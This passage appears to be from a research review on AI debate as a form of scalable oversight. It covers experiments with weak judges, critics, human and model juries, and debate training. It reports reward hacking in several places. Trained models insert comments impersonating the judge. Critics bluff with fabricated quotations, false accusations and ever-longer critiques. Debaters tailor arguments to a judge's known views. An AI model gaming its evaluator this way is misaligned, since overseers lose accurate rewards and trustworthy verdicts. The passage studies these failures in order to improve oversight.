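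The judge also has to check the right claim. *Limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, a small experiment also posted on a forum, had Llama models debate 106 questions about fictional countries that only the debaters had read about. The judge could ask a second model whether the text supported particular claims. When it couldn't ask anything, the larger of two judges sided with the dishonest debater 1.9% of the time. That rose to about 9% with one or two queries and fell to zero with 20, though the sample for 20 was much smaller.

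Two kinds of mistake explain why a few checks did harm. Sometimes the judge confirmed a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater, and then trusted the rest of that debater's case. At other times it checked a roughly true statement by the honest debater, and the second model, which did the fact-checking, wrongly classified the statement as contradicting the text. This second mistake is a fault of the fact-checker more than of debate. The first is more worrying because a dishonest debater can supply irrelevant truths deliberately. Before looking anything up, the judge needs to identify which fact would change the verdict.

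Judges in the main experiment made a related mistake on the logic puzzles. According to the reviews, in at least 89% of the cases where they accepted a wrong answer, they had adopted the proposer's incorrect rule and tested the answer against it. Elasky and colleagues suggest asking the judge to set out the proposer's and critic's accounts side by side and name the check that would best distinguish them.

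### Rejecting wrong answers with one critique

Debate improved on consultancy mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the larger Qwen pair, the proposer wrote about 260 wrong programs. The judge accepted roughly 158 of them in consultancy and 85 in debate, and it rejected around 35 correct programs in both. In the other two pairs that improved, wrongly accepted answers fell by nine or ten percentage points as a share of all verdicts. If the verdicts are to serve as rewards, accepting fewer wrong answers is more valuable than rejecting fewer correct ones.

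*Hard2Verify* (2025) is a benchmark that tests whether models can find the faulty step in a solution to a difficult mathematics problem. Its results are separate evidence that weak judges accept faulty reasoning too readily. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of three verifiers compared there, labelled the great majority of steps correct and could not identify the errors in stronger models' solutions. A critic that finds such errors would therefore correct a common weakness in judges.

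Opus 4.5 instead often rejected correct solutions when it saw only the answer, and these mistaken rejections made up 21% of its verdicts. Hearing the proposer's explanation reduced them to 2.5% but raised mistaken acceptances of wrong answers from 16% to 28% of verdicts. The critic's opening statement reduced mistaken rejections to under 1% and raised mistaken acceptances only to 19%. So the proposer's one-sided explanation gave the judge useful information, but it also made wrong solutions easier to believe.

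Adding a second adviser that did not criticise the first did not have the same effect. In a preliminary test on the two Qwen pairs, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two consultants, each of which wrote and defended its own program without seeing the other's. Macro-F1 rose by a statistically insignificant two points for the larger pair and fell by nearly six for the smaller pair. Debate's benefit on code is therefore unlikely to come merely from using more computation or giving the judge more to read.

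The rebuttals had no measurable benefit. On the pairs that gained, judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases. With the weakest judge, the rebuttals turned 104 rejections into acceptances and 28 acceptances into rejections, but accuracy stayed about the same. Rebuttals probably didn't help because a good objection to a program, such as an input on which it fails, is already small enough to check without further narrowing. A dispute about a long chain of reasoning might need more rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found in 2026 that an extra rebuttal can help in training, particularly when the judge is weak.

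One critique is also much cheaper than a full debate for judging individual answers. Judging an existing answer from the larger Qwen model cost about $0.02 with one critique and $0.06 with a full debate. For the Claude models, the costs were $0.76 and $1.55, respectively. In both cases, one critique also cost less than open consultancy because the judge didn't have to read the proposer's speeches.

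The critics missed a flaw more often than not, usually because they had accepted the proposer's approach. They also invented flaws in correct answers, in 3% to 11% of the programming tasks but under 2% of the puzzles. One critic traced a correct program but skipped a line that updates a counter, so it reported an error that wasn't there. When the proposer pointed to the line it had skipped, the critic repeated the same trace. The judge couldn't run the program, so the false trace looked much like a correct one.

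### An audit before use

*When does debate help a weak judge?* recommends measuring both abilities on a small set of answers from the intended task before paying for critiques on a large scale. The set needs correct labels. The following figures are invented to show the calculation.

Suppose a developer has 200 labelled answers, 120 right and 80 wrong. The judge, reading each answer alone, accepts 110 of the right ones and 50 of the wrong ones. The critic accepts 108 of the right ones and 20 of the wrong ones. For each class,

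F1 = 2 × correct verdicts in the class / (2 × correct verdicts in the class + all errors).

The judge makes 10 + 50 = 60 errors and the critic makes 12 + 20 = 32.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | F1, right answers | F1, wrong answers | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 110 of 120 | 30 of 80 | 220/280 = 0.79 | 60/120 = 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Critic | 108 of 120 | 60 of 80 | 216/248 = 0.87 | 120/152 = 0.79 | 0.83 |

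The critic's advantage is 19 points, similar to the larger Qwen pair's. Almost all of it comes from the wrong answers, which the critic rejects twice as often. If the two scores had been equal, the developer could have stopped here and looked for a better critic or used the judge alone.

To find out whether the judge makes good use of the critiques, the developer next has to show it each answer with its critique and score the new verdicts. A score that stays near 0.64 means the judge is ignoring the critic or misunderstanding it. A score near 0.83 means the critic's knowledge is reaching the judge's verdicts, but a judge that simply copied the critic would score exactly 0.83, so the audit includes reading some of the transcripts to see whether the judge tests the critic's claims. A more direct test would be to write false objections to some of the 120 right answers. A judge that checks the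 objections should still accept most of those answers, while one that copies the critic will reject them.

The labels also need an audit, because errors in them can lead a developer to reject debate for the wrong reason. In earlier work by Elasky and Nakasako on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, judges accepted 90% of answers labelled wrong after a debate, but only 30% when they saw the answer alone. The researchers traced this to faults in the benchmark. In one task, the description said to count both the first and last day of a period, so 1 to 10 January is ten days, but the test required nine. Both debaters reasoned correctly and the judge agreed with them, but the test marked them wrong. An automated review found at least one problem in 57% of the tasks, most often a description with more than one reasonable reading.

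A research plan or a policy report may have no existing labels. Experts would then have to label a sample by hand, and the audit would measure agreement with those experts, including agreement with any mistakes they share.

### An assisted grader or a debate

A commenter on LessWrong who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that the critic in this study has no reason to oppose the proposer. The prompts describe the exchange as a collaborative review in which both participants can win. The commenter called the setup "a scaffolded grader", meaning a grading model with added help, and argued that research on scalable oversight should test the adversarial game.

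The researchers agreed that their game is not adversarial. They had let the critic choose its side to make the comparison with open consultancy fair. They plan to train models on both this collaborative version and a zero-sum one. Under the reward they propose for the collaborative version, the debaters compete when they disagree, receive nothing when they agree on a correct answer, and both lose when they agree on a wrong one.

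Even with this objection, the results are good evidence that a strong, cooperative critic can help a weaker judge grade code and puzzles. They provide little evidence about a critic that gains by getting right answers rejected, because the critics in this experiment seldom attacked a right answer. The judges did poorly when the critic was wrong, which suggests that such a critic might often succeed. If a judge only copies a critic that is honest anyway, the developer could skip the judge and use the critic's verdict. A judge is worth using when the critic can't be fully trusted, and this experiment didn't create that situation.

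The same commenter suspected that macro-F1 had favoured debate, since the score depends on how often a judge says "right". The researchers recalculated the results using balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Random guessing scores 50% however often the guesser says "right". On the three original pairs that gained, debate still beat consultancy by 13 to 14 points in balanced accuracy and by 8 to 11 points in ordinary accuracy, so the choice of measure doesn't explain the result.

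The small number of pairs is a more serious limitation. The critic's advantage matches the gains across the five pairs, but many other differences between the models could match them too. Every judge came from the same developer as its critic, and usually from the same model family, so the two may share blind spots that a judge from another developer would not have. The researchers think this likely and planned to test mixed pairs. All the tasks had answers that a program could mark, and the researchers didn't train any model on the verdicts, so the gains show only that fixed models graded code and puzzles better.

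## Human judges, prior beliefs and juries

The judges in the coding and puzzle experiments were all models, and the researchers gave them no reason to prefer one answer before the debate. Human judges often already have an opinion. If debate helped only people who started out neutral or right, it would be of little use on the questions where supervisors are most likely to make mistakes.

### Little-known facts and contested ones

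Carro and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 507 people. They chose ten scientific and technological developments that few non-specialists know well, such as mirror molecules, exascale computers and supersonic passenger aircraft. Each participant first chose between two general statements, for example that humans have built aircraft that fly faster than sound, or that they have not. The researchers called those who chose the true statement "grounded" and the rest "erroneous", and kept the two groups roughly equal in size.

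Participants then chose between two more specific statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. In one pair, the first statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second was that it only funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. The false specific statement always fitted the false general one. Each participant then read one debate, or questioned one consultant, and answered again.

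Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who had three turns of at most 100 words. In the supersonic debate, one debater pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, and the other replied that nobody can ban something that doesn't exist. The debaters had no verified quotations, and participants were told not to look anything up.

Among the 92 people who judged a debate alone, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among the 80 who questioned a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73, compared with a smaller rise from 58 to 68 with debate.

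The 16-point gain probably overstates the effect, because the debate group happened to start ten points below the consultancy group and below the 50% that guessing would give. Two other groups read the same kind of debate before discussing it with others, and they gained 11 and 4 points. Together, the 324 people who read a debate went from 48.5% to 58.6%, a ten-point gain that is unlikely to be due to chance.

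In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on a subject about which people already had strong views. They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block viral aerosols less well than surgical ones. Half of the 68 judges held mainstream views about the pandemic and half were sceptics. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, with relevant sources to cite, and judges could ask questions between rounds. The judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debates, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% across 448 consultancies.

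The percentages in the two papers also reveal how many judges changed their minds in each direction:

| Study | Protocol | Wrong at first, then corrected | Right at first, then misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| Carro and colleagues (2026) | Consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
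| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |

Debate corrected many judges who started out wrong, but no more often than a single consultant did. Its advantage in both studies was that it misled far fewer of the judges who started out right. In Rahman and colleagues' study, a consultant contradicted a judge who was right in 140 sessions, and the judge gave way in half of them. Open consultancy might mislead fewer of these judges, but neither study tested it on people.

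The studies seem to disagree about who benefits, but the beliefs they measured differed in how closely they were tied to the answers. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiment, the general belief pointed directly to an answer. Among people with the wrong belief, accuracy rose by 24 points, from 20% before the debate to 44% afterwards, so most of them still chose the false statement. Among people with the right belief, accuracy rose by 9 points. Rahman and colleagues found a gain of 7 points for both mainstream judges and sceptics, but being a sceptic barely affected whether a judge was wrong about a particular claim. Before the debate, sceptics were right on 62% of the claims and mainstream judges on 64%.

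Rahman and colleagues also report a 15.2-point benefit for mainstream judges, measured as the difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy. Debate itself raised these judges' accuracy by only 6.9 points, while consultancy lowered it by 7.5. Among sceptics, the difference between debate and consultancy was 4.7 points and not statistically significant.

When a debate corrects a judge's mistake, the judge may have changed their view of the whole subject or only of the one statement. To test this, Carro and colleagues had 89 people read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same topic. After the supersonic debate, for example, the new question was whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. Accuracy was 50.6% before and 58.4% after (confidence interval 49% to 67%), which is compatible with either a real change of view or almost none.

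### Why models gained less

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to eight model judges. The models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so the researchers instructed them to hold the false general belief, in order to have judges that started out wrong. The table shows the judges' accuracy before and after a debate.

| Judge | No induced belief | Induced false belief |
|---|---|---|
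| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% → 90.4% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.8% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 6.1% → 7.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 3.5% → 20.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 78.9% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% → 62.8% | 25.2% → 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% → 58.6% | 44.7% → 13.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% → 47.5% | 11.3% → 17.5% |

Without an induced belief, only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were statistically significant. When judges started with a false belief, debate pushed three of them, including GPT-5.2, further into error.

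Much of Gemma's loss came from the order of the arguments. Gemma judged each debate in both orders and was right 67.7% of the time when the case for the true statement came first, but only 27.3% when it came second. Llama showed a similar difference, and Claude Sonnet 4 did not. The reversed-order check that follows from Kovařík and Carey's analysis would expose this order effect.

Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The human judges lacked the facts, which were probably in the model judges' training data. They also apply their idea that the gap in ability between debaters and judge should be neither very small nor very large. Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close to the debaters, and the small open models too far below them. But they presume that the gap was widest for people, who did benefit from debate, so too wide a gap can't be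 the whole explanation. They call this account tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly.

The induced beliefs also weaken the comparison. Each model had instructions to answer from its assigned point of view, but to revise that view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its false answer may have been following the first instruction, so the right-hand column is weak evidence about how a model would revise a mistake of its own.

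Rahman and colleagues got a much better result from model judges. They gave GPT-4o the demographic details and pandemic beliefs of their human participants. With these personas, it gave the right answer after 78.5% of debates, compared with 69.8% without a persona and 70.1% for the human participants. The personas included views about vaccines, masks and the origin of the virus, which often didn't determine whether a specific claim was true, and the debaters could cite sources. Both differences would make a judge easier to correct.

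Neither study shows that people are better judges than models. Even after losing six points, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 79% of the time, compared with 58% for people on the same questions. The best way to get the right answer to these questions would be to ask a strong model directly. The human gains matter for questions whose answers no available judge knows, but results on little-known facts are only indirect evidence about such questions.

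### Using confidence to decide which verdicts to keep

A supervisor who can't trust every verdict might keep only the confident ones. Carro and colleagues pooled verdicts from people who judged debates alone and people who judged them before a discussion with others. Overall, 61.3% of these verdicts were right, compared with 74.0% of those with a confidence of at least 75. Raising the threshold to 85 left 27.6% of the verdicts, of which 75.0% were right.

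Out of 100 verdicts, the stricter filter keeps about 28, and about seven of those are wrong. The other 72 are right only about 56% of the time, so the supervisor needs another way to settle them. The 75% accuracy for the kept verdicts comes from only about 60 verdicts, so the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

Judges' confidence was a worse guide to their accuracy after consultancy than after debate, because consultancy made them more confident without making them more accurate. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability of being right and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Their confidence after debate was therefore only slightly more informative than a constant 50%, and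 judges who gave ratings above 80% were the most overconfident.

Confident people are also harder to correct. In the same study, debate corrected 61.5% of wrong judges who started with low confidence but only 33.3% of those who started with high confidence. A filter can therefore keep the errors that debate was least able to correct.

The confidence of the models in Carro and colleagues' panels followed their induced beliefs. The researchers calculated how often a randomly chosen right verdict was given with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If confidence were uninformative, this would happen 50% of the time. The figure was 83% to 89% for judges with a true induced belief and 10% to 37% for judges with a false one, so keeping the latter's most confident verdicts would have kept mostly wrong ones. A confidence threshold is safe only after it has been tested on labelled questions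 that include subjects on which the judge is likely to be mistaken.

### Juries and shared errors

Carro and colleagues also tested whether several judges do better than one. They formed 72 groups of three from people who had separately read the same debate, and calculated how each group would have voted. A simple majority was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. In a confidence-weighted vote, each person's vote counts in proportion to their stated confidence, so one person at 90 outvotes two at 40. Weighting the votes this way raised the figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

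Weighted voting gave the best human result in the study, 65.3%, but that is 47 correct groups out of 72, against 45 for the simple majority. With both methods, 14 more groups were correct after the debate than before it, so weighting already had its two-group advantage before the debate. The make-up of the group mattered far more. With weighted voting, accuracy was 86.1% for groups in which most members held the right general belief and 44.4% for groups in which most held the wrong one.

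The case for juries goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785. If every judge is right more than half the time on a question with two possible answers, and their errors are independent, the majority's accuracy rises toward 100% as the jury grows. Judges who share a misconception, like the five who were all wrong about floating ice, do not make independent errors, so the theorem does not apply to them.

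Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far model judges fall short of independence. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, on 1,000 items. For each pair of models, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors. If *k* judges have an average correlation φ, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

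independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this is 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. As more judges join with the same correlation, the number approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6, and never exceeds it.

The panel of nine models reached 72.0% accuracy by majority vote, while its best member alone reached 71.8%. Judges with the same individual error rates but independent errors would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong together on 51 items, where fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

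Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since the two models in each of the three most similar pairs came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Methods that weight judges by their estimated reliability recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy, because a weight can't add information that none of the votes contains.

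Kohli estimates that human panels are about twice as independent. But this test used the answer most of 100 human annotators chose as the right one, so a misconception that most people share would count as correct. The comparison therefore can't show that human juries are free of shared errors.

These models judged sentences rather than debates, but small models that mark answers against a reference solution show the same pattern. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) found that juries of three added only 0.06 percentage points to accuracy once it was near 89%.

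### Discussion among judges

Jurors can also talk to each other before they vote. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, groups of two to four people discussed the debate for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When a person instead discussed the debate with two models, the person's accuracy rose by three points, which was not significant.

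Among the model panels, discussion helped only the diverse ones. Each panel had three or seven judges, either all copies of Claude Sonnet 4 or a mixture of five models with different personas. Discussion raised accuracy in the mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%. In panels of seven copies, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, but the change was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Because the mixed panels varied both the models and the personas, the experiment can't show which kind of diversity helped.

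The copies tended to conform to the majority. In panels of three, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25% of the time, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of minority judges adopted the majority's answer, and accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Most of that loss came from panels whose majority had started with the true belief. Laddha and colleagues likewise found that structured discussion between small models lowered accuracy in every configuration they tried.

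Moving from three judges to seven made no significant difference in any format. This result doesn't generalize far, because the researchers fixed the majorities at two to one and four to three, and gave half of the panels a majority with the false belief. A vote among seven copies can't correct an error that four of them are instructed to hold. The experiment shows that adding judges doesn't correct a shared bias, but it didn't test large panels whose members make different mistakes, or voting in mixed panels.

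The evidence favours choosing human jurors who are unlikely to share a misconception, and collecting their verdicts separately instead of holding a discussion. For a model jury, the first step is to calculate the correlation between the judges' errors on labelled examples. If the correlation is near 0.4, most of the money spent on judges beyond the first few is wasted.

### Questions with no agreed answer

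All of these measures need a right answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) studied moral dilemmas and disputed opinions, such as whether artificial general intelligence is a threat to humanity. They asked four models each question repeatedly and in different words, and kept the 145 questions on which every model gave a stable answer. The models then debated each other before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku.

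Debaters won more often when they defended the answer they gave when asked directly. The researchers take this as support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The judge may instead have shared the debaters' usual answer. It chose the same side of a question in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing. The researchers think the judge's prior views played a substantial part in this, though some questions may have had a stronger side.

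Argument quality didn't explain the wins either. A second model compared individual arguments with the debaters' identities hidden, and it rated those that went against a debater's usual answer as clearer and more relevant.

The debaters adapted to their audience too. When the researchers described a judge whose views conflicted with the debaters' and then let the debaters choose a side, they often switched to the judge's side, but they rarely switched without a description. Debaters who know the judge's opinions may therefore mostly repeat them, so on such questions it is safer to hide the judge's identity and assign the sides.

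A verdict on a question of this kind records which case a particular judge found more convincing, and it can't certify that an answer is true. It could also be used to predict how a specified group of people would judge, much as doubly-efficient debate defines truth by the raters' answers, but someone would have to choose the group and check the prediction against its members' judgments. The factual claims in the arguments can still be checked in the usual way. For the rest, a more informative report would give the verdicts of judges who held different opinions before the debate, along with those opinions. The 2025 experiment used a single judge model, so it can't show how often such judges would come to agree.

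## What happens when models are trained to win debates

Most experiments with AI debaters did not train the models to debate, so a judge could do well simply because the models seldom used arguments that would fool it. Training models to win rewards those arguments too, so over thousands of debates it in effect becomes a search for the judge's weaknesses. Only an experiment that trains the debaters can show whether having an opponent stops them from learning to fool the judge.

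### An early gain on hidden stories

Training debaters first clearly improved judge accuracy in 2024, after a 2023 attempt had produced no significant improvement. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, two copies of a Llama 3 model with eight billion parameters debated questions about the QuALITY stories, which the judge couldn't read. The model wrote two versions of each speech it was learning from. Software played out the rest of the debate from each version, and the model learned to prefer the one that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The reward didn't depend on which answer was correct.

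This time, training models to win debates raised judge accuracy by four percentage points on 433 questions. Training consultants to persuade the same judge had no clear effect. The researchers had first trained the judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on human verdicts because the ordinary version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

By the end of training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as at the start. Consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of the material they quoted in their second speech repeated the first. The researchers then had the transcripts judged by GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training. The debaters that did best with the original judge also did best with GPT-4o (a correlation of 0.98), but the correlation for consultants was only 0.51. Apparently, the debaters had learned to present evidence, while the consultants had learned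 tricks specific to the original judge.

The opponent's replies made little difference to the judge's accuracy. The judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 75% of the time when it read two consultants side by side, each defending one answer without seeing the other's case. An opponent probably helped more during training, when a debater who made an unsupported assertion had to compete with one who offered a quotation.

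The researchers assigned the sides in this experiment, so a debater could learn to argue better but not to choose better answers. To test whether a model's own answers improve, researchers would need to let the debater choose which answer to defend.

### Training with and without a critic

Kenton and colleagues ran such a test in August 2026. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same throughout and could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The model in training started slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

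The experiment compared three sources of reward. In the single-player version, ordinary RLAIF, the judge read the proposer's solution and decided whether its final answer was right. In the debate version, the judge also read a short critique, and the same model learned to play both proposer and critic. The third version, RLVR, based rewards on the answer key and gave a rough upper limit for the performance of the other two.

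| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | Judge's MCC during training | Accuracy after the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone (RLAIF) | 72.6% | Fell steadily | Fell |
| Judge with a critic (debate) | 74.7% | Held for much longer | Stayed close to the peak |
| Answer key (RLVR) | 77.3% | No judge | Levelled off |

Adding the critic recovered about 45% of the gap between RLAIF and the answer key. This gain of two percentage points is small, and Kenton and colleagues consider the last two columns more important. Without an answer key, a developer can't see when accuracy peaks and sees only the reward, which under RLAIF kept rising while the answers got worse. A method that stays near its best level is therefore worth more than one that briefly reaches a similar level and then declines.

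When trained without a critic, the model found it could win by adding comments to its solutions in which it impersonated the judge or an opponent. About 90% of its solutions contained such comments by the time training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Over the same period, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. When trained with a critic, the model did not start adding such comments, although it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty.

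When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems, the ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than the ability to solve them. They suggest that a trick that exploits a weakness in the judge can work on almost any question, while each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a few exploitable questions in a training set could affect a model's behaviour on all the others.

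The comparison rests on only three RLAIF runs, four debate runs and one RLVR run. The paper gives a 99.9% probability that debate's peak is higher than RLAIF's, but the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent, which Kenton and colleagues acknowledge makes the figure overconfident. They also had to cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate, and only half of each batch trained the proposer. A model that learns more slowly may take longer to discover how to fool the judge, so a single-player run at the lower rate would be a useful check.

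Irving and colleagues worried that debaters who became honest might forget how to expose lies, which could let lying return in a cycle. To look for such cycles, Kenton and colleagues played proposers against critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. Both sides improved early on and then roughly levelled off, with no clear cycling. The opponents were only about 5% of the training run apart, so the test could have missed a slower cycle.

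### Critics that bluff

Critics received more reward when the judge rejected a solution, whether or not the solution was correct. Some had instructions to act as an "honest broker" and confirm correct solutions, and others to make the strongest case against every solution. Both kinds often conceded at the start of training, but by the end they behaved alike and rarely conceded. Some of their objections concerned real gaps in the reasoning, and others were quibbles about wording, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex.

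Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by switching off its step-by-step reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critics now won mostly by bluffing. They made up quotations from the solution, falsely accused the proposer of misreading the question, and added emphasis with bold type and capitals. The judge was easily swayed, and its MCC fell faster than the ordinary judge's.

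Letting the proposer reply to the critique made up for much of this. With the weakened judge, debate with a reply did better than debate without one, which did better than RLAIF. Accuracy with a reply nearly matched the level reached with the ordinary judge and a single critique. With the ordinary judge, adding a reply gave no further benefit. *When does debate help a weak judge?* had found that rebuttals made no difference to verdicts on debaters that were not being trained, but it warned against assuming that the same would hold in training.

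The replies did not make the exchange more honest. The proposer also started writing in capitals and making accusations. But the judge paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw both sides' arguments.

The critic could exploit even the ordinary judge. Kenton and colleagues report that in early runs with no limit on the critique's length, critiques grew longer and longer, the judge favoured the longer text, and the critic won almost every time, after which the proposer's accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this. Kenton and colleagues conclude that judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless some rule restricts the players. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

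Developers would keep only the proposer's first answer after training, so a critic can lie and still do its job if the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose a proposer gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and the judge accepts 90% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The judge's verdict is correct on 80 of the 100. If the critic's bluffing lowers those acceptance rates to 50% and 20%, the verdict is correct on only 56. But the gap between the rates is still 30 percentage points, so the proposer has as much incentive to improve as before. Training can fail if the critic wins nearly every debate. If the judge accepts 2% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, the difference is too small for training to distinguish from noise in the votes.

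The same reasoning may explain why hostile instructions did little damage. Kenton and colleagues told some proposers to give wrong final answers. Their accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the usual peak, since solving the problem was still the easier way to win. With the weakened judge, critics told to mislead kept inventing errors throughout training, but the proposer still improved about as much as it did against ordinary critics. This was a mild test, because a model that had learned to deceive in earlier training might not unlearn it so readily.

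A further experiment suggests that the judge limits debate more than the critic's knowledge does. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the answer key while the proposer stayed fixed. When the reward depended on classifying solutions correctly, the critic learned to do so. When it depended on getting the judge to reach the correct verdict, the critic improved slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent to learn from, or the judge may have changed them too rarely. The task adds to the difficulty because the verdict concerns only the final answer. Even if the critic exposes a gap in the reasoning, the judge may still have to solve the problem to find out whether the answer is right.

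### Results that seem to disagree

Kenton and colleagues contrast their work with a concurrent experiment that also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. The proposer became more accurate in that experiment too, but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking increased during training rather than decreasing.

The two experiments used problems of different difficulty. In the concurrent one, the model, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen, could already solve most of the problems, and models could already correctly judge most solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the experimenters capped the model's reasoning at 768 tokens (roughly 600 words), which left it something to learn. Under these conditions, a critic has few real errors to find and few tokens to look for them with, so bluffing may be its best strategy. In the other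 experiment, the problems were harder, and a critic could often win by finding a real mistake.

Difficulty can't explain everything, because the Gemini critics also hacked the judge when nothing limited the length of their critiques. In both experiments, critics rewarded for every rejection learned to make false objections. Those objections became dominant in only one experiment, but the two used different models, problems and rules, so we can't tell which difference was responsible. The proposer improved in both, which can happen even as the judge's verdicts get worse, because right answers can still earn more reward than wrong ones.

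Experimenters can imitate training with less compute by generating many arguments and selecting the most successful, which also lets them vary one side of the debate at a time. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, did this in 2026 on 28 problems in programming, grid puzzles and formal proof. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. A weaker Qwen model scored the resulting debates. Selecting the solutions with the best scores imitates training the proposer, and selecting the critiques that lower the score most imitates training the critic.

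When the judge saw no critique, choosing the solutions it rated highest lowered accuracy on the programming problems, which is judge hacking on a small scale. Adding a critic reversed the decline. Adding replies raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs. Arcadia Alignment also tested a proposer without a critic, giving it as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate had used. Debate still worked better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the proofs.

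Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy compared with using a critic that was given instructions but not optimised. A follow-up posted with the results found that extra critiques helped mainly because averaging several made the judge's score less variable. Choosing the harshest critique gave a further benefit only on the programming problems, and only when the proposer could reply.

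One of the programming problems shows that a stronger critique can expose a wrong solution, but also that the judge may overlook an error in the critique. The task was to find how many random steps a walker needs, on average, to visit every point of a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula from a single example. A weaker critique tested the formula on several small cases and concluded that it fitted them all, which led the judge to give the solution a 59% chance of being right. A stronger critique used a star with two arms of length one, for which the formula gives 6, and said that the correct answer was 4. This brought the judge's estimate down to zero. The formula is wrong, but the correct answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach the first tip and an average of four more to reach the other.

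The finding that critics need no optimisation conflicts with the Gemini experiments, in which a proposer trained with a fixed critic did no better than one trained with RLAIF. Kenton and colleagues concluded that training the critic alongside the proposer is essential, although those runs were preliminary. The results may differ because the proposer was under different amounts of optimisation pressure. Selecting the best of 20 solutions leaves the model unchanged, so the critic faces the kind of solution it could already criticise. Over a long training run, the proposer can develop habits that a fixed critic cannot counter.

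Selection also treats each problem separately, so a trick can't spread from one problem to the rest, as impersonating the judge did. It can only pick from what the model already writes. Arcadia Alignment regards success under selection as necessary but not sufficient for a protocol to work in training. Selection is most useful for ruling out bad protocols before a training run.

Model size probably matters as well. Guan and Hou's small models learned very little from the prover-estimator game, so they never became good enough to exploit a judge or help one.

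In each of these experiments the judge stayed fixed while the debaters improved. Kenton and colleagues expect strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward to find flaws in it, however intelligent the source, unless something in the training process counteracts this. Adding a critic is one way to do so. Another would be to retrain the judge as the debaters change, using questions with known answers. Comparing the two would help to explain why debate works. If critics reveal errors that the judge could never find alone, debate should still outperform training without a critic after retraining has removed the judge's flaws. If critics mostly stop the proposer from exploiting those flaws, a retrained judge might do nearly as well without a critic.

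### What sets the pace of judge hacking

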